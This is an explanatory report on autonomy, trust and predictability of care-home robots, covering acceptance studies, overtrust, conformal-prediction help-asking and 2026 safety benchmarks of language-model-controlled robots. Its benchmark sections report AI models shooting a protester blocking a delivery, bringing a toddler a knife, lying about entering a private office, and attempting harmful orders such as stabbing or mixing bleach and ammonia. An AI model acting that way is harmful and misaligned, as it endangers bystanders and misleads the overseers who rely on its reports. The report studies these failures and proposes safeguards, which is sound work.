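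The two studies only loosely fit the idea that people accept less autonomy in more critical tasks. People were happy to leave reminders to a robot, although forgetting a heart pill can be as dangerous as taking the wrong one. Mitzner's participants also preferred human help with bathing and dressing, even though a dressing mistake such as a badly buttoned shirt is harmless. Both samples were small, and the participants were judging a robot they had seen briefly or not at all, in homes where they were in charge. A care home resident who gets her pills from a robot the management bought does not have the same control.

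Lukas Retzer and Cornelia Niessen interviewed 20 German-speaking workers in 2024 for *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*. Ten worked in care, five worked in hospitality and five built prototypes in a factory. Most expected a robot to understand speech, talk to people and notice how they were feeling, but none expected it to settle conflicts. Care workers wanted the least autonomy on average, and some thought that a robot should do nothing until it had an order. Even the strictest would let the robot carry out a human's decision with some independence.

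Only care workers worried about cameras in intimate situations, the dignity of old and sick people, and patients who might become confused and aggressive, and only they wanted the right to refuse to work with a robot. They were also the only group to mention potential harm to human life as an obstacle, so the interviews can't separate criticality from privacy and dignity as reasons for caution. The care group was twice as large as either of the others, which gave it more chances to raise a unique concern. No participant had relevant experience of working with robots.

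In *Towards Natural Language Environment*, criticality can't explain much, because the participants were only tidying a virtual flat. All 52 were aged 18 to 34 and came from one college, and they worked in 13 groups of four, with one person playing the human and three playing robots. Players acting as robots with arms put dirty dishes in the sink with full autonomy in 13 of 14 cases, but put clean dishes on the shelf with full autonomy in only 5 of 11, because the shelf was too high for them to reach without help.

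In the interviews afterwards, some participants raised privacy concerns and wanted to keep robots away from certain rooms or belongings. One said the thought of a robot in the bedroom made them feel watched. Another worried that a robot with too much autonomy would put away things people were still using. Many also said they would rather assign the tasks themselves, but the human had led most of the coordination in only three of the 13 sessions, so people may hand over more control than they say they want to.

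Acceptance therefore seems to depend on criticality when the decision is about medicine. For other jobs, it seems to depend at least as much on privacy, dignity and the robot's ability. Researchers could test this with tasks that rate high on one of these factors and low on another. Helping someone choose underwear is private but nearly harmless, while checking a carbon monoxide alarm is impersonal but could save everyone in the building. If people want a human to help with the underwear but would let a robot check the alarm, a criticality grade poorly predicts what they will accept.

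### One hospital robot on different wards

In *Robots in Organizations* (2008), Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi used observation and interviews to study how staff at a hospital responded to an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on the post-partum wards, which look after mothers who have just given birth, fitted the robot into their work and social life, while staff on the medical wards resisted it.

The robot worked in much the same way everywhere, but the medical wards were busier and more cluttered, so it got stuck more often there. Staff on those wards had little tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot took more effort than it saved. It would have had the same LORA level on every ward, so the hospital could not have used that level to predict which staff would resent it.

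An interruption may also do more harm on one ward than another. A nurse who is measuring out a drug may lose count when a robot announces a delivery, while one who is chatting loses only a moment. "Delivering supplies" can therefore be more critical on a medical ward even though the supplies are identical. Giving the robot less autonomy could make this worse, since it would need the nurse more often. The robot would need more autonomy, at least in sensing, to wait until she had put down the syringe.

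Mutlu and Forlizzi studied a single hospital whose wards differed in patients, workload and layout, so their study doesn't show how much each difference mattered. Still, a manufacturer that fixes the level of autonomy at design time is guessing what will suit every ward that uses the robot. The hospital should be able to change when the robot arrives, how it announces itself and whom it calls for help, and it should ask each ward about these settings again after about a month.

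### Following a robot that has already made a mistake

Paul Robinette and colleagues found that some people followed a robot even after noticing its faults. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), a robot labelled as an emergency guide led each volunteer to a meeting room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit at the back, away from the marked door through which they had entered.

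All 26 followed it. The researchers then tried worse failures on another 16 people. In one version the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Of the six people who saw this, two tried to go in, two stood beside the robot until the experimenters fetched them, and two left by the way they had come.

Most of the volunteers were students, and some may have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have followed a lit sign just as readily. In the researchers' earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggested that people under time pressure may have come to see the robot as an authority figure.

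Other experiments, none of which involved smoke, partly support this finding. Maha Salem and colleagues (2015) had a home robot make unusual requests of 40 people. Those who had seen it behave erratically rated it less trustworthy but were about as likely as the others to comply. Compliance depended more on whether the effects of a request could be undone, so people were paying some attention to the consequences.

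Serena Booth and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside a locked student residence at Harvard and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did. When the robot appeared to be delivering food, 16 of 21 did. These bystanders hadn't agreed to take part in a task with a robot, and they were much less cautious when it seemed to be doing a job.

In Robinette's experiment a hidden researcher controlled the robot, so in LORA's terms it was close to teleoperation, but the volunteers couldn't see that. Just as people blame a robot more when it seems autonomous, they may follow it because it seems autonomous, and lowering its actual level of autonomy won't change this. LORA also has no entry for a robot that directs people, as this one did when it supplied the plan that the volunteers carried out by walking.

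A designer therefore can't count on bystanders to ignore a robot that is obviously wrong, even if the robot has no role in an emergency. If the fire alarm goes off while a robot is serving drinks, residents may follow it because its lights are on as it drives back to its charger. The home could have the robot pull over to the wall, switch off its lights and announce that it is not a guide.

### Protection that needs no operator

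A bystander has no controls and may trust the robot too much, so her protection has to come mainly from the robot and the building. Factories have usually relied on barriers. *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics' own account of its humanoid Digit, reports that the company kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers, even after improving the robot's safety controls. Early versions had a remote emergency stop, and then a safety controller outside the robot. If the robot lost contact with that controller, it fell over, which was a new danger. The company then put a separate safety computer inside the robot to step in if the main software failed, and added a stop that brings the robot to rest before cutting the power.

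In September 2026 the company announced Digit 5, which it intends to work without them. Its press release, quoted in Pearl's *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (2026), describes a robot that monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In the promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (2026). Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it also gives visual and sound signals before it moves.

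A wheeled robot can usually just stop. In Tech Briefs, Melonie Wise, formerly Agility's chief product officer, explains that this isn't enough for a humanoid because it has to balance actively and its work involves touching things, whereas wheeled robots stay safe mainly by keeping their distance. A humanoid has less far to fall if it has already lowered itself.

The robot decides to sit without anyone's approval. It senses, plans and acts alone for this one function, which is about as critical as any it has. This goes against the usual argument for less autonomy in critical tasks, but it seems right, because the harm could occur before any operator reacted and an unnecessary squat wastes only a few seconds. The case for autonomy would be weaker if the safe response were less obvious, as it is with a pill.

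There is little evidence yet of how well it works. Claims Journal reports that the company's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours, but earlier Digits worked behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how safe people nearby would be. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, expects Digit 5 to ship in 2027. He also describes a pendant that lets a human manager stop the robot immediately, so the company isn't relying only on the robot's own responses.

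Agility Robotics limits what it calls cooperative safety to a robot sharing a space with people "at a safe distance" from them. The company started with factories because it could check its assumptions about the people there, and it expects shops and homes to need much more advanced technology and more evidence. Many of those assumptions would not hold in a care home. The corridors may be too narrow for people and robots to keep a safe distance, and a robot sitting in one would be in the way of anyone using a walking frame. A resident with dementia who sees a robot sink to its knees might go over to help it up.

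Detection would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a robot takes six drinks a day to each of 40 residents, one at a time, and passes five people on each trip. That makes 1,200 encounters a day. If it fails to detect one person in 10,000, it will miss somebody about every eight days. Most of those people would not be harmed, because the robot wouldn't be heading straight for them. But a home needs to know the miss rate for people who are seated, stooped or lying on the floor, not just for warehouse staff walking upright.

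Sound signals help people who can hear and interpret them. In *Towards Natural Language Environment*, some participants found it easier to follow what the robots were doing when the robots talked to each other aloud, while others found the talk eerie, as if there were extra people in the house. A home could also give bystanders a large stop button on the robot, at the height of a walking frame. On a humanoid, the button would have to lower the robot before cutting the power.

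## What unpredictability means and how frameworks treat it

Unpredictability is the degree to which a given person can't foresee what a robot will do in a given situation, so the same robot can be predictable to its engineer and unpredictable to nearly everyone it meets. For example, a sound signal warns a resident that a robot is about to move, but she still has to guess where it will go, whereas the engineer who wrote its route planner might not have to guess.

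### Four reasons for a surprise

Suppose the drinks robot usually turns right outside room 9, and one morning it turns left. At least four things could explain this:

- The surroundings changed. Someone left a hoist in the right-hand corridor, and the robot went round it.
- The nurse can't see the robot's reasoning. It turns left whenever its battery is low, because the charger is that way.
- The software varies at random. It rated both routes about equally good and picked one by chance.
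- The robot learned something that its designers didn't specify. Training taught it to avoid crowds, and it took five coats on a rack for a crowd.

The home can investigate by recreating the scene, with the same battery charge, and sending the robot through twenty times. If it goes left on some runs and right on others, chance is probably involved. If it always goes left, the staff can change one thing at a time, by moving the hoist, charging the battery or taking away the coats, until it turns right again. Then they can ask the engineers whether the design explains the left turn. If it does, the nurse only lacked information. If the engineers are also surprised, the robot probably learned the behaviour.

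These kinds of unpredictability need different remedies. A screen that shows "battery low, going to charger" would solve the nurse's problem with the hidden rule. But it can't show a random choice before the software makes it, and engineers can't write a message about a behavior they don't know the robot has.

Random variation became much more important once language models could control robots. A language model usually chooses each piece of its output at random from a calculated probability distribution, so it can respond to the same scene in different ways. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested models controlling a simulated delivery robot armed with a gun. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. A single test would have had a 30% chance of showing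 no shooting.

The unpredictability here had several sources, since the protester was a change in the surroundings and nobody had specified that a delivery robot should shoot people in the way. Engineers can make a model always choose its most probable output, but a camera rarely records exactly the same picture twice, so the robot's behaviour may still vary.

### Why reliability is a separate matter

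*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) treats predictability as part of reliability, since people have to predict a robot's behaviour to use it. Predictability and reliability often go together, but a robot can have one without the other.

A robot is reliable if it does its task correctly nearly every time. Suppose the drinks robot plans a new route each morning according to how busy the corridors are. Every resident gets the right drink by eleven, so the robot is reliable. But the nurse can't tell whether it will reach room 12 at half past nine or half past ten, so she can't arrange to be there. Another robot gets stuck every day on the raised strip outside room 7. It is unreliable, but the staff know where it will get stuck, so someone waits there to lift it over.

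The robot that gets stuck may well be easier to work with, because people can prepare for a failure they foresee. But preparing only helps if someone has noticed the pattern and people can prevent the harm. A robot that always gives the resident of room 12 the wrong pills is also predictable, but a doctor treating the resident may be the first to notice the pattern.

### Making a robot easier to read

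The usual remedy for unpredictability in HRI is transparency, the degree to which a person can tell what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. Alonso and de la Puente quote Miller's view that transparency is "essentially the opposite of unpredictability". This slightly oversimplifies the relationship, because a person can understand how a die works without being able to predict the roll, and most people can predict what a lift will do without understanding its machinery.

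Researchers also use the word for quite different things. An exoskeleton is transparent if its wearer feels no resistance from it. For an accident investigator, a robot is transparent if its recordings reveal why it acted as it did, which helps to establish accountability but comes too late for the nurse. The scheme that would help her most has three levels, which a pill robot's screen could cover like this:

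- State, goals and plans: "Carrying pills to room 12."
- Reasoning and limitations: "Waiting. Wristband unreadable."
- Projection, including the chance of success: "Arriving in two minutes. Read the wristband on 48 of the last 50 visits."

A robot can also show where it is going by how it moves. Roboticists call a motion legible if an observer can tell its purpose by watching. For example, a robot heading for a door on the left can start to curve left early, which helps a visitor who never looks at the screen.

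### Where the frameworks put unpredictability

Beer and colleagues cover unpredictability through the environment, the robot's reliability, and its transparency and feedback, rather than as a separate variable. A designer who followed their framework would consider the hoist in the corridor and the missing battery display. Beer and colleagues also expected robots to learn, and they list intelligence and learning among the variables that affect human-robot interaction.

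LORA uses the same ten levels for robots that learn and robots that don't, because the levels depend only on who senses, plans, acts and takes the initiative. A robot that finds its own way to room 12 on a nurse's order is at level 8 whether an engineer wrote its route-finding rules or a neural network learned them from examples. A designer could work through the five guidelines again each time, but only if someone finds out that the robot has learned something new.

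Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman argued in 2007 that unpredictability grows as the human gives up direct control. A person can get more out of a machine by directing it closely, which takes work, or by leaving more to it, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. Alonso and de la Puente describe the same trade-off. At low autonomy the operator knows how the task is going because she does almost all of it, but has a lot to keep track of.

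Robots generally seem to become less predictable as they gain autonomy, though there are exceptions. The hospital robot that carries infusions drives without an operator, yet anyone who has watched it a few times can say where it will go. If someone has fixed its route, staff can give up steering it and lose little of their ability to predict its movements.

Even operators who control a robot directly can't always predict what it will do. For *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) spent two years observing people who worked with a rover exploring a distant desert, to find out what prevented common ground, an accurate, shared understanding of the robot's surroundings, plans and actions. When the rover had little autonomy, its operators didn't know what it could perceive, and when it had a lot, they didn't know why it had acted as it did.

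So as the rover became more autonomous, there were different things its operators didn't know, not just more of them. An observational study of one project can't show that autonomy alone caused this change, since people may also have gained experience over the two years. Still, the finding suggests that a nurse who steers a robot by camera needs to know its blind spots, while a nurse who only gives it a destination needs to know why it acts as it does. A robot that changes its level of autonomy during a round needs a screen that can show both.

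Kim and colleagues come closest to treating unpredictability as a kind of autonomy. Non-deterministic autonomy, one of their six forms, is how much of the robot's behaviour people left unspecified before it started running. A robot has very little of it if an engineer tells it to go forward one metre, turn left and go forward another metre, and much more if she tells it only to reach room 12. This definition concerns what people specified beforehand, while LORA describes who does what during the task.

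Kim and colleagues considered measuring this autonomy by the number of "if" statements in the robot's code, or by the variety of environments it might run in. Neither satisfied them, because the program would still determine what the robot did in a given situation. Counting "if" statements is even less useful for learned models. A neural network may contain billions of learned numbers and hardly any "if" statements, so by this measure it would be barely autonomous.

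The taxonomy groups human involvement before the robot runs with specification of what it will do, but learned models also separate the two. Hundreds of people may work on a model for months without anyone specifying how the robot should behave at the door of room 12. The definition also omits who must be able to foresee the robot's behavior. A fully scripted robot has no non-deterministic autonomy, but it can still startle a visitor who doesn't know what it is programmed to do.

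Coactive design, which starts from how team-mates depend on one another, makes predictability a requirement. Johnson and colleagues list it among the challenges of making a machine a good team-mate, along with transparency and directability, or how easily others can redirect the machine. They argue that making machines more independent won't meet these challenges. Instead of assigning a level of autonomy, they use a table of what each side needs from the other at every step. Before a nurse approves a pill, for instance, she needs to know the robot's reasons and how confident it is, and the robot needs information about her preferences and any constraints on what it may do.

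This is probably the most useful approach for a care home, because staff can use it to work out who has to foresee what, and how early. The nurse at room 12 needs two minutes' notice that the robot is coming, the kitchen needs to know whether it will be back by noon, and neither needs its exact path. But such a table lists only what information the nurse should get, not how accurate it must be, so a robot that reports 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time would meet the requirement and still mislead her. The approach also covers only teammates, so a home would have to add what bystanders need.

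### Robots run by general-purpose models

Most of this work assumed that engineers had built or trained a robot for particular jobs. Companies now train general-purpose AI models for all kinds of work, and engineers connect them to robots later. In November 2026, two such models ranked above every system designed specifically for robot control, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

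In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT Astra run a humanoid in a kitchen it had never seen. The robot explored the room, and Astra used the data to build a computer model of it. Astra could then choose from a small library of skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. Someone said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it and throw out a bad carton. Without a scripted sequence to follow, the robot used stored images to find the right drawer, handed over the medicine and then threw the carton away.

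On LORA's scale, this is about level 8, the same as the Charité robot driving to a room that a nurse has chosen, although the humanoid could surprise its user in many more ways. The term "non-deterministic autonomy" describes the difference better, because engineers provided the skills in advance but left their order open. A coactive designer would also ask what the robot needs to know from the person. "My medicine" was clear enough in that kitchen, but in a home with 40 residents the robot would have to know who was speaking. The demonstration shows that such a system can fetch medicine, but not how often it would fetch the wrong medicine.

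Other tests do measure success, including Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and then ten scored episodes, each in a new scene. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded most often, in 61 of 100 scored episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

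The 61% is an average of very different results. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, while no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. An observer could have predicted the outcomes of those four tasks quite well after a few episodes, but 61% would have been a poor guide to any of them. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. In the coffee task, a model could spill up to 5% of the water and still succeed, which would be lenient if the water were hot and a resident were sitting at the table.

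A model's success also depends on the rest of the robot. Researchers at Anthropic found in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which poorer camera images lowered the scores of all four general-purpose models. It also describes a separate test in which Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without the record. In the two failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. A care home therefore can't assume that a model will behave the same way on the home's robot as it did on a different one.

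In the humanoid test, the models kept only the notes and code they had written during practice. People can read those files, which might help them foresee what a robot will do. A nurse wouldn't want to read them, but an engineer could check whether a robot had written itself a bad rule about medicine.

### What an average success rate hides

Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make, on average, 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the daily total will be between about 80 and 120 on 19 days out of 20. A manager can therefore predict the total fairly well, but a nurse can't predict which movements will go wrong.

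She also can't tell how serious the errors will be. Suppose 120 of the 10,000 movements consist of handing a cup of pills to a resident, which is three rounds a day for 40 residents. The same 99% fits very different robots:

| Where the 100 daily errors fall | Errors in handing over pills | Success rate for pills |
|---|---|---|
| All in harmless movements, such as gripping a napkin twice | 0 | 100% |
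| Evenly across all movements | 1.2 | 99% |
| All in handing over pills | 100 | 17% |

The last row is unlikely but consistent with the average. A robot with a higher average success rate isn't necessarily safer. A robot with a 99.9% success rate makes only ten errors a day, but if one of them gives a resident someone else's heart medicine, most people would prefer a robot that makes a hundred errors a day that all involve napkins.

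Criticality and an overall success rate are therefore not enough to choose a level of autonomy. In the earlier model of supervision, *p* has to be the error rate for the critical movement itself, and a robot with a 99% overall success rate could have a *p* of zero or of 100 out of 120. With the alert nurse from that model, supervision is never worth its cost in the first case, but in the second it is worth it whenever an error would cost more than about one euro.

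Unpredictability probably also lowers *d*, the share of errors the nurse catches. If the robot fails only on handwritten labels, she can concentrate on those, but if it might fail anywhere, she has to watch all 10,000 movements equally closely, which nobody can do.

### Tests of physical safety in 2026

Several groups have tested directly for grave errors. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always responded well to text descriptions of the situations, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these aren't rates to expect in a real home. But the results show that a care home can't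 find out what a robot will do by asking its model what it would do.

Asking the robot afterwards may not work either. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. This weakens transparency as a remedy, because a false explanation may leave a nurse worse off than none. A separate record of the robot's position would at least let her check what it said.

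Other tests concern harmful orders. In September 2026 the evaluation group Robocurve published RoboHarm, which 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) describes. Three models controlled a real pair of robot arms and received five dangerous instructions 20 times each, including to stab a baby doll and to mix bleach with ammonia. GPT-6 Astra attempted the act in 97% of its trials and completed roughly six in ten. Fable 5.1 attempted 80% and completed 34%. MolmoAct2, an open model built for robots, never refused but completed only 6%, so the protection came mainly from its lack of skill and will disappear as models improve. The 97% in the title of Downing's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (2026) refers only to Astra.

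*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 refusals in 300 trials, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task. That model must be Fable 5.1, which therefore refused that task every time and attempted the other four every time. Its behaviour varied very little, but a user who saw it refuse once would have been wrong to expect it to refuse the other tasks.

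*LEASH* (Huang, 2026) covers more kinds of danger with RoboRisk, a set of tests with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots. Some tasks test whether a model refuses a harmful request or repairs an unsafe plan. Others involve hazards that arise during the work, injected instructions, or events the model has to remember. Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, generally had high harm rates.

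Results differ between models. In the delivery experiment, Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. That is reassuring, but even a model that fires no shots in 30 runs of a scene could, at 95% confidence, have a true shooting rate of almost 10%.

### Grading a task when nobody can list the errors

Grading a task's criticality requires listing what could go wrong. That list is short for a robot that carries a tray along a preset route, but for a humanoid controlled by a general-purpose model it includes nearly everything its body can do. Most people would give fetching something for a toddler a low grade because it sounds harmless, and would let the robot do it alone. That grade would be badly wrong if the robot brought back a knife.

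Restricting the robot makes more sense than grading every task by the worst thing it might physically do, because those grades would no longer distinguish fetching water from fetching pills. A locked cupboard keeps medicines away from a drinks robot whatever its model outputs, and a speed limit reduces the harm from a bad movement. Popular AI draws a similar conclusion from RoboHarm, that a model's refusals are too weak a boundary and the machine itself needs limits. Such limits make the robot less useful, since the humanoid in the kitchen could fetch the medicine only because it could open the drawer.

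Huang's remedy is extra software that uses a separate decision model to review the task, each action and each irreversible operation. It reduced harm with all six models and largely preserved their ability to complete tasks. The last check resembles a criticality rule because it singles out irreversible acts. It applies to whatever the robot is about to do, even if no one listed that action beforehand. But the planner and all the checks share one safety policy, so a danger that the policy omits may get past all of them.

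New models also make earlier test results outdated. Nine of the ten highest-ranked systems in Playground's November list were less than about three months old. A home that changed models every three months and repeated the 25-day trial of its pill robot each time would spend more than a quarter of its time testing. It could instead keep an older model whose faults the nurses know, and accept that a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes.

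## When a robot should stop and ask a human

A care home can't foresee every mistake a robot run by a general-purpose model might make, but it can have the robot ask a nurse when a mistake seems likely. How sure the robot must be before it acts alone could depend on the task's criticality, so that it needs to be fairly sure to bring a blanket and very sure to hand over a heart pill. Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a user allows much less error from a surgical robot than from one that tidies a living room.

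A language model's confidence scores can be much too high. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that accounts for this by checking the model's scores on cases where people already know the right answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to robots that plan with language models, in a system called KnowNo, for "know when you don't know".

### How KnowNo decides

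Suppose a nurse tells the robot to bring a resident her usual drink. KnowNo works in four steps:

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks a letter, and the software reads off the probability that it gives to each one.
3. Every action whose probability reaches a threshold enters a set.
4. If the set holds one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to a person, who picks the right action or, if it isn't there, halts the robot.

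The threshold comes from a calibration set, which is *N* earlier situations that people have labelled with the correct action. For each situation, the software calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. This score is high when the right answer would have surprised the model. The software sorts the *N* scores from smallest to largest and takes the *k*th, where *e* is the permitted error rate and

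*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *e*), rounded up to a whole number.

If that score is *q*, the set includes every action whose probability is at least 1 − *q*. The correct action is then in the set with probability at least 1 − *e*.

The guarantee holds because the score of a new situation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places when ranked among the others. The chance that it is among the lowest *k* is therefore at least *k*/(*N* + 1), which is at least 1 − *e*. This works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model produces larger sets and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E, the plans still met the target, but the system needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

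### An example with 99 cases

Suppose the home has 99 calibration cases, in which the 90th smallest score is 0.70 and the 99th is 0.97. For the resident's usual drink, the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to thickened water, 0.12 to plain water, 0.05 to juice, 0.02 to tea and 0.01 to an unlisted option.

| Permitted error rate *e* | 100 × (1 − *e*), rounded up | Lowest probability that enters the set | The set | What the robot does |
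|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90th score | 0.30 | Thickened water | Brings it |
| 0.01 | 99th score | 0.03 | Thickened water, plain water, juice | Asks |
| 0.005 | 100th score, which doesn't exist | None | All five | Asks, as it would about anything |

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats a missing score as infinite, so the set includes every answer. The guarantee still holds in the last row, but only because a set of all the answers can't leave out the right one.

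To avoid this, the home needs at least 1/*e* − 1 examples. That is 9 for an error rate of 10%, 99 for 1%, 199 for 0.5% and 99,999 for one in 100,000, so tasks that tolerate fewer errors need more calibration data. The minimum is rarely enough, because it sets the threshold at the most surprising score in the calibration set, and a single wrong label could then make the robot ask about nearly everything. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label a calibration set for one-step tasks. If that set had 400 examples, labelling the minimum of 99,999 at the same pace would take about 375 hours.

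Leaving out the "+ 1" would hide the problem. With 99 examples and *e* = 0.005, the rule would then pick the 99th score, and the robot would start acting alone on evidence that can't support the promised error rate. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures while a robot works, uses an uncorrected threshold of this kind and describes the resulting error level as approximate.

The home could also collect an unlucky set of examples. With 99 examples and *e* = 0.01, about one calibration set in a hundred would leave a true error rate above 4.5%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, consider 1,000 examples sufficient for most purposes, but that barely meets the minimum for an error rate of one in a thousand. To guard against an unlucky set, Ren and colleagues used a stricter threshold, so that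 the target would hold with 99% confidence. With 400 examples, the lowest error rate their formula can then support is about 1.1%.

### How often the robots asked

KnowNo's results are now mainly of historical interest because the models behind it are so old. In an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%, a mobile robot chose the right plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% without help. It asked for help in 67% of cases, compared with 81% under a simpler rule with the same success rate. The robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, which KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover. In a food-sorting task with a target of only 75%, a robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

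In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) tried to reduce the number of questions by penalising the model during training when a wrong action entered the set alongside the right one. They tested a small model on errands in a simulated grid of rooms and objects, and compared it with the same model after ordinary training.

| Target success rate | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Errands with no questions, CoFineLLM |
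|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

The special training cut the robot's questions by nearly three-quarters at the loosest target but by only about 7% at the strictest. If critical tasks are given strict targets, they benefit least from the training. Even a 96% target is far too low for tasks involving pills.

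How often a robot asks for help depends on more than the permitted error rate. In *SafePath* (2025), a navigation planner hands over to a human if its candidate routes differ too much. With the permitted error rate fixed at 10%, requiring the routes to be more similar raised the handover rate from zero to 35%.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can physically do whatever it plans. The software predicts the results of ten possible movements and describes them in words. A model then chooses among these descriptions and "none of the above". If the model's prediction set contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to guide its arm and later learns from the correction.

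They calibrated the system with 80 situations and a target of 85%. When it sorted cups into bins, people intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control software disagreed. The researchers counted each question as one step of intervention, which is reasonable for someone sitting beside the robot but would understate the burden on a nurse who has to cross a ward.

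The robot also acted wrongly with cups more often after it learned from corrections. Before the extra training, it succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, acted wrongly in three and asked for physical help in seven. Afterwards, it succeeded in 34, acted wrongly in six and never asked for physical help. With so few trials, the increase in wrong actions could be chance. If it is real, having more successes and fewer requests for help is worth the extra errors with cups, but not with pills.

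### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all the robot's tasks, so it can hold even if the robot often makes errors with medicines. According to *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a method can't guarantee the same coverage for each individual case without producing degenerate sets, which would be useless to a nurse. The home can calibrate separately for medicines, but it then needs enough medicine examples to meet the minimum on their own.

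New cases must also resemble the calibration cases. A resident with an unusual diet, a new supplier's packaging or an updated model could break the guarantee without warning. Some changes do no harm. In *CoFineLLM*, the model got 98% of errands right in a smaller grid with unfamiliar objects, above its 95% target. But *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026), a study of software that recognises people's activities, found that uncertainty scores were little better than chance at spotting activities the model had never learned. The scores still helped to rank likely errors when recordings of familiar activities had frames missing. A pill robot could therefore ask for help with a blurred label on a familiar medicine but misidentify a new medicine with high confidence.

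Conformal prediction also counts a wrong blanket and a wrong pill as one error each, and the robot's confidence doesn't correct for this. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), robots detected people with an average confidence of 0.87 and cabinets with 0.61, and the people were the closest and most safety-critical objects. A robot that kept less distance from objects it was more confident about would pass closest to people. Confidence explained about 9% of the variation in risk, while obstacle geometry explained 37%.

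One remedy is to limit harmful actions instead of errors. *CORA* (2026), a system for software that operates a phone, sets its threshold so that the average rate of harmful actions it carries out stays below a chosen limit. This is just as demanding, because with 99 calibration examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold must block every harmful action among them. People also have to label each action as harmful or not, so a bruise would count the same as a death.

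### Setting the threshold from the cost of an error

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, puts a cost on each kind of mistake and calculates when the robot should act, ask or refuse. In the main version, carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20 points, asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2, and asking about a clear one costs 1. If *p* is the probability that an instruction is clear and the only alternative is that it is unsafe, acting has an expected cost of 20(1 − *p*). Asking costs *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*. Acting is cheaper when

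20(1 − *p*) < 2 − *p*, or *p* > 18/19.

The robot must therefore be about 95% sure. If the penalty for an unsafe action is 100 points, the threshold rises to 98/99, or about 99%. This links criticality to confidence more directly than choosing *e* does, because changing the penalty for an error also changes the threshold. The home still has to decide how many unnecessary questions are as bad as one wrong pill.

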